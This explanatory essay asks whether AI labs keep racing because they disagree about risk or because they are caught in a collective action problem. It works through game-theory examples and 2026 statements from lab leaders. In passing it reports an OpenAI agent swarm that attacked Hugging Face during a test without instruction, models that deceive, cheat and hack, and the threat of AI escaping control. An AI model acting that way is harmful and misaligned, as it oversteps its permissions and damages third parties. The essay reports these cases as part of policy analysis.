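# Why AI development has not slowed: disagreement about risk or a collective action problem

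## What separates a disagreement from a collective action problem

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have warned for years that AI could do catastrophic harm, either because people misuse it for cyberattacks and bioterrorism or because AI systems escape human control, yet they have kept developing it quickly. There are two common explanations. One is that the people able to slow development do not agree that the danger justifies slowing. The other is that they do agree, but none will slow while rivals continue. This would be a collective action problem, in which all would prefer that everyone slow, but each has reason to continue while others might. The two explanations call for different remedies, because evidence of danger may persuade someone who doubts it but does little to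 change the behavior of someone who already accepts it and won't slow before a competitor does.

The events of autumn 2026 are consistent with either disagreement about risk or a collective action problem. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Then on November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR worked from internal company data and staff interviews, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating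 AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A lab would behave as Anthropic did if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down but expected its rivals not to, or if its leaders liked how restraint sounded but did not want it.

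### Who sets the pace

How freely a lab's leaders can choose what to train and when depends on who controls the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, since together with the employees they can overrule the trust. A handful of people at Anthropic could therefore decide to slow down without asking outside investors, but the business might not survive the decision. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. On the same reading,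 the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Investors fund AI training, though they don't schedule it, and they have a great deal to lose. According to figures in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), about 40% of the American stock market and a record third of the country's wealth depend on expectations about AI. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely despite the talk of one.

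Governments can order every lab in their territory to slow down, or allow the labs to agree among themselves to do so. Of the three steps in Amodei's plan, a lab can take only one on its own, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic has committed to doing this alone. Common limits among labs in democratic countries would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Limits that also bind authoritarian states would need diplomacy. President Trump saw the September calls for a slowdown as a threat to America's lead over China, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

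The explanation may differ from group to group. Lab leaders could be in a collective action problem, each willing to slow down only if the others do, while the government that could make them all slow down does not think the risk warrants it.

### The test question

The test is whether an actor would slow AI development if every rival verifiably did. If it would not, that points to disagreement, because the actor judges the risk, the usefulness of delay or what would be lost by waiting differently from those who want to slow, and removing the competition would not change its course. If it would slow, but only if its rivals did, that points to a collective action problem. An actor that would slow whatever its rivals did faces neither obstacle.

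At the Davos meeting in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. His answer began "I think so", according to an account by the journalist Robert Wright reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Amodei also preferred a slower pace but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Both sound like conditional cooperators, actors that will slow down if they can confirm that the others are slowing down too. But such statements commit them to little while nobody is offering an agreement.

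It also matters which proposal someone says yes to, since they could accept a pause and refuse pacing, or the reverse. Slowing is any deliberate cut in the speed of capability gains, pausing is a temporary stop, and pacing is holding gains to a rate that safety work can match. Chang asked about a pause, while Amodei proposes pacing in his essay and says explicitly that this does not mean halting training or technical progress.

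Jensen Huang would probably answer "no" to the conditional question. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which labs train their models. At a San Francisco conference in the week of Amodei's essay, he argued against slowing down, saying "Run as fast as you can." Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the remark from a Guardian report. Huang was not answering the conditional question, so his "no" is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

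Actors that would slow alone are harder to find. Anthropic was one on paper until February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety policy removed a commitment to pause under certain conditions, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic still holds this position and will host the evaluators by itself but do the rest only if the industry does.

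The question is about a joint bargain in which rivals hold back only as long as the actor does. An actor may badly want that bargain and still be tempted to cheat on it if the others would go on slowing regardless. The example further down shows when an actor can want the deal without being willing to keep it unsupervised.

### What people disagree about

The disagreement that matters for deciding whether to slow down is about the danger of racing over the next few years, rather than the overall probability of catastrophe. People who share a gloomy view of AI in the long run can differ widely on this danger. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without anyone having told them to. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a swarm just as badly behaved, but more capable, could take over the internet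 with a network of hijacked computers. A reader who sees the incident as one company's blunder will think the danger is much lower.

People also disagree about what delay would achieve. Two people who both put the danger at 30% can disagree about slowing down if one of them thinks an extra year would be wasted. Amodei's change of mind was largely about this question. Amodei thinks the proposals to pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had; it would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and hack, and Amodei now believes a year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) collected the objections she kept hearing to any slowdown, and several concern the use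 of delay. One is that slowing down only postpones death by a few years. Another is that safety work goes best just before the dangerous system arrives, so it is better to get close quickly and then stop.

People who agree about how dangerous AI is may also disagree about how much it matters to get its benefits sooner. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who gives most weight to people now alive will count the deaths that each year of delay would bring, while someone who thinks mainly of later generations can accept a short delay because those generations would still benefit. Grace lists a further argument, that advanced AI would reduce other threats to human survival enough to offset the threat it poses itself.

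People also disagree about who gains if one side slows. The usual fear, which Axios attributes to both American labs and policymakers, is that China would take the lead. Grace reports the same worry about companies, that pressure to slow works best on the careful ones and so lets the reckless ones reach advanced AI first. She doubts that foreign winners would be so much worse, since "probably any humans with vast intelligence at hand" would have a similar chance at a good future. Taken literally, fear of a rival's gain is not an objection to everyone slowing together. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would not reduce the labs' commercial advantage or America's lead. Someone who still opposes a joint slowdown on these grounds probably doubts that anyone could verify the rival's restraint, or wants to widen the gap that a joint slowdown would freeze.

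### Two labs and one number

The following example is an illustration and not an estimate. Its numbers are invented, and they carry no information about real labs.

Two equal labs each choose whether to race or slow down. If no catastrophe occurs, each gets 8 when both race and 6 when both slow down, and when only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. If either lab races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and both get 0. If both slow down, there is no catastrophe. The expected payoffs when either lab races are therefore the amounts above multiplied by 1 − p, while the payoff for mutual slowing remains 6.

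| Outcome for a lab | Expected payoff | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 12(1 − p) | 10.8 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Both race | 8(1 − p) | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Both slow | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It slows alone | 2(1 − p) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Game | | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

If the rival races, racing has the higher payoff, because 8(1 − p) is greater than 2(1 − p) for any p below 1. The rest depends on two comparisons.

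Both labs prefer mutual racing to mutual slowing when 8(1 − p) is greater than 6, or when p is below 0.25. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Treaties and inspectors would not help, because neither lab wants both to slow down.

Racing alone beats mutual slowing when 12(1 − p) is greater than 6, that is, when p is below 0.5. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual slowing to mutual racing, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. At p = 0.4, each lab gets 4.8 if both race, 6 if both slow down, and 7.2 if it races alone. Both would agree to slow down, but each would break the agreement if nothing stopped it.

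When p is above 0.5, a lab no longer gains by cheating on a rival that slows. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but each will chase a hare if he doubts the others. Each lab does best by slowing if its rival slows and racing if its rival races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Without trust, both may race. At p = 0.9, two labs that race expect 0.8 each, when they could have had 6 each by slowing together. Neither gains by stopping alone, because one racer is enough to create the whole danger. A lab would stop by itself only if its exit made the world much safer. If a lone racer carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, for instance, a second racer would have to raise that chance above 87.5% before either lab would gain by dropping out.

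Journalists tend to call any race that no one can afford to quit alone a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios and Transformer both use the term for the labs. But a lab that slows alone loses out in all three games, so this cannot show which one the labs are in. A better test is what a lab would do if it were sure the others would slow. A chief executive who says "we would slow if they did", and would do so without supervision, is describing a stag hunt. Scholars also disagree about the label. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier work that treats the race between states as a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

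Now suppose the first lab puts p at 0.1 and the second puts it at 0.4. The second lab would prefer a mutual slowdown, from which it expects 6, to a shared race, from which it expects 4.8. The first lab expects 7.2 from a shared race, so it would not agree to slow down. Both labs race, the first because it prefers to and the second because the first does. An observer who interviewed only the second lab would report a collective action problem and would be right about that lab, but the first lab's low estimate of p prevents a deal.

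Change the beliefs to 0.3 and 0.6 and the labs still disagree, by the same margin as before. But both now prefer mutual slowing, the first by 6 to 5.6 and the second by 6 to 3.2. What they lack is assurance or enforcement. The lab at 0.6 needs only assurance that its rival is really slowing. The lab at 0.3 could still gain 2.4 by cheating, so the deal has to include something that takes the gain away, such as a penalty. (Each must also know roughly what the other believes. A lab at 0.6 that wrongly takes its rival to be at 0.1 has no reason to open talks.)

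Whether the labs face a disagreement or a collective action problem thus depends on their beliefs about risk, so the two explanations are linked. Persuading the lab that puts the risk at 0.1 to raise its estimate to 0.3 would not end the race, but it would turn the disagreement into a collective action problem. That would be progress, because agreements can solve collective action problems but not disagreements about risk.

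The other disagreements move the thresholds. If slowing only halves the danger, mutual slowing is worth 6(1 − p/2), and a lab prefers it to mutual racing only when p is above 0.4. If slowing does nothing for safety, it is worth 6(1 − p), which is less than 8(1 − p) for any p below 1, so even a lab that thinks catastrophe is 90% likely prefers mutual racing. Placing more value on earlier benefits has an effect similar to doubting that slowing helps. If the payoff of mutual racing is 10 instead of 8, the lower threshold, below which the labs are in deadlock, again rises to 0.4. A bigger prize for getting ahead moves the upper threshold instead. If the lone racer's payoff is 18 instead of 12, that threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 while the lower one stays at 0.25, so an agreement to slow is just as worthwhile but harder to keep.

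Grace made the same point with a toy game. Each side that builds AI loses one unit, a lone builder takes ten from the other side, and everyone loses ten in a catastrophe. When catastrophe is very unlikely, each side always builds. At even odds, each does what the other does. When catastrophe is nearly certain, neither builds, because a builder would give up a unit and gain nothing. The pattern also holds in at least one much richer model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), where racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low and is ruled out when risk is high. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round taken alone is a deadlock, but the risk that builds up over the rounds can make mutual caution better for both sides. The pattern fails in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared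 Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which describes a race where the runner-up gets almost nothing and greater danger deters no one.

### When the labs agree and others pay

So far the only losses in the example are the labs' own. A real catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no say in the speed of development, which economists call an externality. The philosopher Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, points out that AI's dangers, like its benefits, reach people who never use it. He compares the problem to a subway that every resident wants but would rather not pay for, so regulation is needed because goodwill is not enough. The comparison assumes that the labs, like the residents, all want the thing they fail to provide, which is not the case in a deadlock.

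Suppose both labs agree that p = 0.2. Each expects 6.4 if both race and 6 if both slow, so they race, and neither would trade the shared race for a shared slowdown. Now suppose a catastrophe would also impose a loss of 100 on everyone else. Racing gains the two labs a combined 0.8 and gives everyone else an expected loss of 20, unless faster AI brings public benefits worth as much. The public may well agree that p = 0.2, but the labs would still answer "no" to the test question. More evidence about the risk would not change their answer, because the dispute is over who bears the risk.

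In this example, a lab that felt only 2% of the public's loss would be indifferent between the shared race and the shared slowdown, and a lab that felt more would prefer the slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and likewise note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has some legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much this duty affects the company's decisions. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus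 on those risks. The omission is weak evidence about the founders' priorities, since a prospectus is meant to warn investors. Still, the people who would bear most of the loss have no vote at the company and no say in any agreement the labs might make with each other.

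## The case that labs and governments disagree about the risk

One answer to the externality argument is that a large enough catastrophe would kill AI developers too, so they cannot leave the losses to other people. Matthew Barnett made this case in a May 2025 comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. He disagreed with *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), which had argued on the same site that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a coordination problem. AGI here means AI that matches the smartest humans at nearly everything. On Sharpe's account, everyone might privately think the race is mad, but nobody wants to be the cautious one while others pull ahead.

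Barnett argued that an AI that destroyed the world would kill the engineers and investors behind it and wipe out the billions of dollars in equity that labs hold. Developers therefore cannot dump the harm on outsiders as a factory dumps waste in a river. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach far more people than the staff of whichever lab finished first. If developers share a good part of both the loss and the gain, they already have reason to choose something close to the pace that would suit everyone, and when they go fast, they do so because they think the risk is worth taking.

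Barnett borrowed the reasoning from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner weighs permanently higher consumption against a one-time chance of extinction and stops developing AI when the added risk outweighs the added growth. Suppose two actors agree that the next stage of AI would bring gains worth 5% of everything they would lose in an extinction. An actor who puts the risk at 1% goes ahead, and one who puts it at 10% stops. Neither is trying to beat the other. Barnett thinks the apparent race between labs has the same explanation, and called its cause "epistemic, not game-theoretic". In his view, most people think extinction is less likely than effective altruists do, or care more about the benefits.

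Jones's model explains how disagreement could produce fast development, but its planner has no rivals, so it cannot rule out competition as the cause. Another commenter pressed Barnett on this. A lab whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn 50% margins, so it may see falling behind as a threat to its survival. Its leader may also reason that a rival's AI would kill them just as surely as their own, and so count only the risk their lab adds, which may seem small enough to accept for a better chance of winning.

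In a smaller example from Sharpe, two people agree that pressing a button has a 10% chance of killing them both. If they survive, whoever pressed it gets $1 million, and each press raises the risk of the next by 10 percentage points. They share the danger equally and agree on every number, but if either expects the other to press, that person has a reason to press first, while the risk is lowest.

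Barnett granted that a small lead can make the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy, and that AI would probably advance more slowly without competition. But Barnett doubted that competition pushes the pace far above what is best for society, and noted that export controls, tariffs and regulation slow it down. The two sides therefore disagree about how much competition speeds up development, and neither argument settles this. The other commenter thought that most AI companies would reject a permanent ban even if they had no rivals, but that the leaders who really expect AGI would want a year or two for safety testing. If so, Barnett's explanation accounts well for the lack of a permanent ban but poorly for the lack of a short delay.

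### What Zuckerberg and Huang said

By September 2026 the leaders of two of the world's largest technology companies were publicly making a similar case. Three days after Amodei's essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that each lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than it can safely train its models. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) also reports his argument that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He said Meta had held back Muse, its AI agent, for several months to make it safe and secure, without asking anyone else to do the same first. He also gave a commercial reason, quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026): "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them".

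Jensen Huang of Nvidia took the same position that day at Dreamforce, a conference in San Francisco, where he urged companies to run as fast as they could. "We don’t need any new laws. We don’t need new regulations," he said, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. He argued that existing market forces are enough to keep AI products safe, in remarks reported in Chinese by 鲍 in *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够*. Huang said a company that finds its product unsafe should stop and fix it, but he called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

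Later that week Huang told CBS there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. But as Hong (2026) shows in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, he accepts that safety concerns are legitimate. He thinks engineers should deal with them and existing law should hold companies to account.

Huang and Zuckerberg disagree with Amodei about different things. Huang disputes the probability of catastrophe. Zuckerberg's post, as reported, gives no probability; what he disputes is that one lab's safety depends on what the others do. He even treats one kind of race as a danger, since he urged companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". (An agreement limited to recursive self-improvement might therefore cost Meta less than its rivals, though nobody seems to have offered him one.)

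Both men would probably say they would not slow down even if every rival verifiably did. If a lab can make its models safe by choosing its own pace, it is already going at the right speed, whatever its rivals do. A joint agreement would either change nothing or slow it more than necessary, so it has no reason to coordinate. In the two-lab example, such a lab estimates the danger of a shared race as near zero, which places it in the deadlock region.

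Zuckerberg came fairly close to giving this answer outright when he declined to join a concrete proposal that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI had backed. Huang has also been clearer than he was at Dreamforce, telling CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can regardless of anyone else. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, sees a reversal, since Huang had earlier said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. But the two statements are consistent if Huang thinks a company should slow down only because of the state of its own product, and not because of an agreement with other companies.

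The Muse delay is decent evidence that a company can hold back a product on its own without being ruined. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Muse went to the top of Apple's App Store after its release, and that OpenAI released a rival product in response. The delay is much weaker evidence about the pace of AI development, because a company can keep training stronger models while it holds back a finished one. The month after Muse came out, Meta released two new models that Zuckerberg said had reached the frontier.

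Politicians disagree too. President Trump said that existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and others wanted to suspend work on superintelligent AI until federal safety rules were ready, and members of both parties proposed giving the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down a system that was getting out of control. A government this divided tends to do nothing, so the labs decide how fast AI develops.

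The researcher Carl Shulman, another commenter on Sharpe's post, added that the American and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from taking reckless risks if they believed the danger was serious. But he thought they would need to be far more certain of the danger with a foreign competitor in the race than without one. A government with only a moderate belief in the risk might therefore fail to act because it had rivals.

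### How disagreement alone keeps development fast

A joint slowdown needs everyone's agreement, but any lab can carry on alone, so when opinions about the risk are split, the most optimistic lab gets its way. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines the general problem. It describes a group whose members can each take some step alone, and who all want to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Each member judges this separately and sometimes gets it wrong. If the step is in fact harmful, one member who overrates it is enough to make it happen, so the group takes harmful steps too often. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, expecting them to do little harm, when plenty of other people could have introduced rabbits and had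 not.

In their model, the step has a true value V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each member sees V plus a random error, and p is the chance that the error is large enough to make a harmful step look good. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N members judge a harmful step correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead by mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that the next step in AI development is unsafe, and that each of five labs has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. With one lab it would be 20%, and with ten about 89%. If the five labs face three such steps and their errors are independent each time, the chance that at least one lab takes an unsafe step is about 96%.

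The labs in this example are neither greedy nor racing. They need not even be biased, since Bostrom and his co-authors assume errors that are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The group's average estimate may be quite accurate, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic one. This is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's view that each lab should judge the safe pace for itself, because the unilateralist's curse can make that arrangement fail even when every lab is sincere, competent and public-spirited.

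The 67% figure assumes that the labs' errors are independent, and a comment on *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* warns that this kind of calculation fails if they are not. Labs hire from one another and read much of the same research, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If they shared all of them, the chance that any lab proceeded would fall to 20%, and whenever one proceeded, all five would. The true chance is presumably between 20% and 67%.

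The labs are also unlikely to be equally careful. Suppose four of them each have a 5% chance of misjudging the step and the fifth has a 60% chance. The chance that at least one proceeds is again about 67%, but almost all of it comes from the fifth lab. Making the four careful labs infallible would lower the figure only to 60%, while halving the fifth lab's error rate would lower it to 43%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the members of a group talk to each other first, and that each hold back if it alone wants to proceed. A lab in that position should ask why everyone else with similar evidence concluded the opposite. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how much better than doing nothing a step should look before a member takes it, assuming that the true values of possible steps and the errors in judging them each have a standard deviation of 1. If there is only one member, it should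 proceed whenever a step looks better at all. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two members and to 1 with four.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that the curse needs correcting. It points out that history does not clearly support the advice to conform, as the original paper concedes. Barnett similarly argued that if a worried regulator can veto a beneficial step, the most pessimistic judge decides and good things happen too seldom. Whether to worry more about harmful steps being taken or beneficial ones being blocked depends on whether rapid AI progress is good overall, which is what the two sides disagree about.

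### One unconvinced lab

Suppose four labs accept the danger and a fifth does not. The fifth lab's disagreement creates a collective action problem for the other four. They would slow down if the fifth did too, but each expects to lose by slowing while the fifth races, so they race as well, like the more worried lab in the two-lab example. Their chief executives could truthfully say that they are racing because of competition.

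Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as the reverse of the curse, since one member can block something that needs everyone to take part. In their example from Norse myth, the god Baldr could return from the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

In October 2026 Forlini called Meta "the weakest link", arguing that its refusal could prevent any slowdown even if every other company agreed to one. Meta had become a more important holdout by then. In its own tests, its new models beat OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding, and the independent testing company Vals ranked one of them first on cybersecurity tasks. Meta also planned to spend $145 billion on computing in 2026, about twice as much as the year before.

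Restraint can be worthwhile even if one party holds out. Larks, a commenter on Sharpe's post, listed three things that might happen if one country paused alone. The other country might gain a large enough lead to be careful, feel less hurry and pause as well, or slow down because it had been copying the country that paused. Shulman thought the first two less likely and saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to close.

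The third possibility also applies to companies, as long as the company that refuses to slow down is behind and learns from the leaders. It would have given other labs a better reason to slow down without Meta in September, when Meta was still catching up, than in October. A lab with a clear lead could also use part of its lead for safety work without being overtaken, but only until the lead runs out.

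A known holdout also makes it easier for other labs to make promises. A lab that offers to slow down if everyone else does risks little when it can count on Meta to refuse.

### Where the beliefs come from

The disagreement explanation takes people's beliefs about risk as given, but lab leaders are not a random sample of opinion. Somebody who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build would probably not found a lab, and an employee who came to think so might leave. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". If the job selects for optimists, the calculation above understates the chance that at least one of the five labs proceeds with an unsafe step. If each lab's chance of misjudging such a step is 35% rather than 20%, that chance rises from 67% to 88%.

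But many people who run labs are worried about the risk. In October 2023, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at between 10% and 25%, and Sharpe's post collects similar remarks from Altman, Musk and Hassabis. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that presents itself as more safety-minded. So people can run a lab without a low estimate of the risk, as long as they believe that building AI is still the right thing to do. A founder who puts the risk at 25% can hold that belief by trusting their own lab to be more careful than the others, which is easy to do when judging oneself.

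Self-interest may also directly shape what people believe about the risk. After Barnett's criticism, Sharpe conceded that the original claim of a coordination problem was not quite accurate, and said instead that the race gives people powerful incentives not to think too hard about the downsides. Hong notes that Nvidia's market value has jumped along with demand for AI, and a slowdown could hurt its sales. In *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, Barmann (2026) read Zuckerberg's post as an attempt to stop anything from getting in Meta's way while it caught up.

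But people on the other side have interests too. Huang said that executives who warn of doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and that they really want relief from existing laws. He probably meant the antitrust rules that make it risky for competitors to agree on a slower pace. Barnett likewise argued that people who want a pause have motives to play down the benefits of AI. Since each side can explain the other's beliefs this way, motives are weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

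A more informative test would be whether someone's belief changes when their interests do. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown in September, when Meta was behind, and again in October, after he said it had reached the frontier. This is only weak evidence against the idea that he just wanted time to catch up, because a company that has recently spent heavily to reach the frontier has new reasons to keep going.

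A self-serving belief can still be sincere, and a person who holds one would answer "no" to the test question. More evidence of danger may do little to persuade someone whose income depends on doubting it, but a change in incentives might change their mind. If competition itself makes lab leaders underrate the danger, the race causes some of the disagreement, and some leaders who reject a slowdown today might see the case for one if they no longer had to win.

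### What liability and markets leave out

Zuckerberg and Huang both rely on outside pressure to keep labs careful, but this pressure is inadequate for some large harms because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the firm can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Everyone else bears the other 90%. If the catastrophe also stopped the courts from working, the firm would not have to pay even the $1 trillion.

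The same limit weakens Barnett's point about equity, because a lab's shares cannot fall below zero. If falling behind would bankrupt the company, its shareholders lose as much by losing the race as they would in a catastrophe, so the threat of catastrophe does little to deter them. The risk to developers' own lives is a better safeguard, but only against disasters that would kill them. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could do enormous damage without harming the people responsible.

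Customers punish the faults they notice and suffer from. They have less reason to avoid an agent that serves them well but harms someone else, and they have no say over a model that has not been released. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test, before customers could respond by leaving.

A defender of market pressure could reply that large failures usually follow small ones, and that the small ones hurt a company's business. If an agent leaked its users' data, Meta would lose customers and face lawsuits, so holding Muse back made commercial sense as well as being cautious. This pressure can make a lab careful long before the stakes become enormous, but it would not help if a model behaved well until it was capable enough to do serious damage.

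Huang could reply more simply that a gap in liability doesn't matter if the risk of catastrophe is 0%. That is consistent, but it requires the risk to be very close to zero, not just low. For the trillion-dollar firm, a risk of one in a thousand would still leave other people with an expected loss of $9 billion that the firm had no financial reason to prevent. The labs themselves do not claim that the risk is zero, as Dina points out; they publish risk estimates and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

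## The case that concern is shared and competition prevents restraint

Zuckerberg and Huang trust customers, courts and existing law to keep each lab careful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, had argued that these pressures are weaker for AI than for most products, and that competition weakens them further. They assumed that many AI companies would like to take less risk than the market pushes them to. If so, the companies have a collective action problem, and each can sincerely want more caution while rushing to build its own systems.

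A carmaker that sells faulty brakes loses customers, pays the people it injures and answers to a regulator. All three pressures depend on somebody finding out that the product is unsafe. Buyers of AI systems usually can't, just as airline passengers can't check the plane's software. Developers have trouble too, because they don't fully understand how their own neural networks reach decisions. An overconfident company may also, in good faith, test too little. Courts can hold a company liable only for harm they can trace to it, which is hard when the harm is a general loss of trust in what people read online. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and a company that dislikes the rules can move to another country.

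Rapid progress makes restraint harder. If one new system could put a company years ahead of its competitors, the company might gain that advantage before customers or courts could penalize it for neglecting safety.

Suppose several labs each test a new model for six months before release. One of them cuts the testing to three months and moves ahead. The others do the same to catch up, and all of them end up roughly where they started, but with riskier models. Askell and colleagues think this could go on until winning was barely worth it. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom is that regulators, courts and customers limit how far a company can cut testing. In 2019 AI labs faced no comparable limit.

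The argument holds only if developing AI faster gives a company an advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers can copy the leader's research and sometimes do better, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. The argument also requires that companies want more safety than they provide. Askell and colleagues believed that many did, but they had little evidence. In July 2026, more than a thousand lab employees provided some evidence that they do.

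### How much trust a lab needs

Askell and colleagues describe two companies that can each cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. A company should cooperate if

t × a + (1 − t) × b > t × c + (1 − t) × d

where t is its confidence that the other company will cooperate. Its payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect.

The two-lab example fits this formula if cooperating means slowing down. With a 60% risk of catastrophe, the four payoffs are 6, 0.8, 4.8 and 3.2, so a lab should slow down if it is more than 67% confident that its rival will. At a 90% risk, the confidence needed falls to about 11%. At a 40% risk, a lab does better by not slowing down, even if it is certain that its rival will.

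A change in any of the formula's five quantities can make cooperation more likely. Trust rises if labs let outsiders see how they work. Labs gain more from mutual restraint ("shared upside") if customers will pay extra for products they know to be safe. A lab that holds back alone loses less ("low exposure") if the labs have agreed in advance that the winner will share its profits. A lab gains less by racing alone ("low advantage") if the government fines companies that skip safety tests, but it is more tempted to do so when a rival is close behind. A race among all the labs looks worse ("shared downside") after an accident that could have happened to any of them, as the attack on Hugging Face perhaps could have.

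These changes can be small. At a 60% risk, moving any one of the four payoffs by one unit in the helpful direction lowers the confidence a lab needs from 67% to between 52% and 54%. If a and b both rise by one unit, the required confidence falls to 39%.

Trust and incentives also affect each other. A lab that visibly trusts or distrusts its rival gives the rival a reason to respond in kind.

### What the labs offered

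As early as 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The offers made in 2026 concerned the pace of the whole industry.

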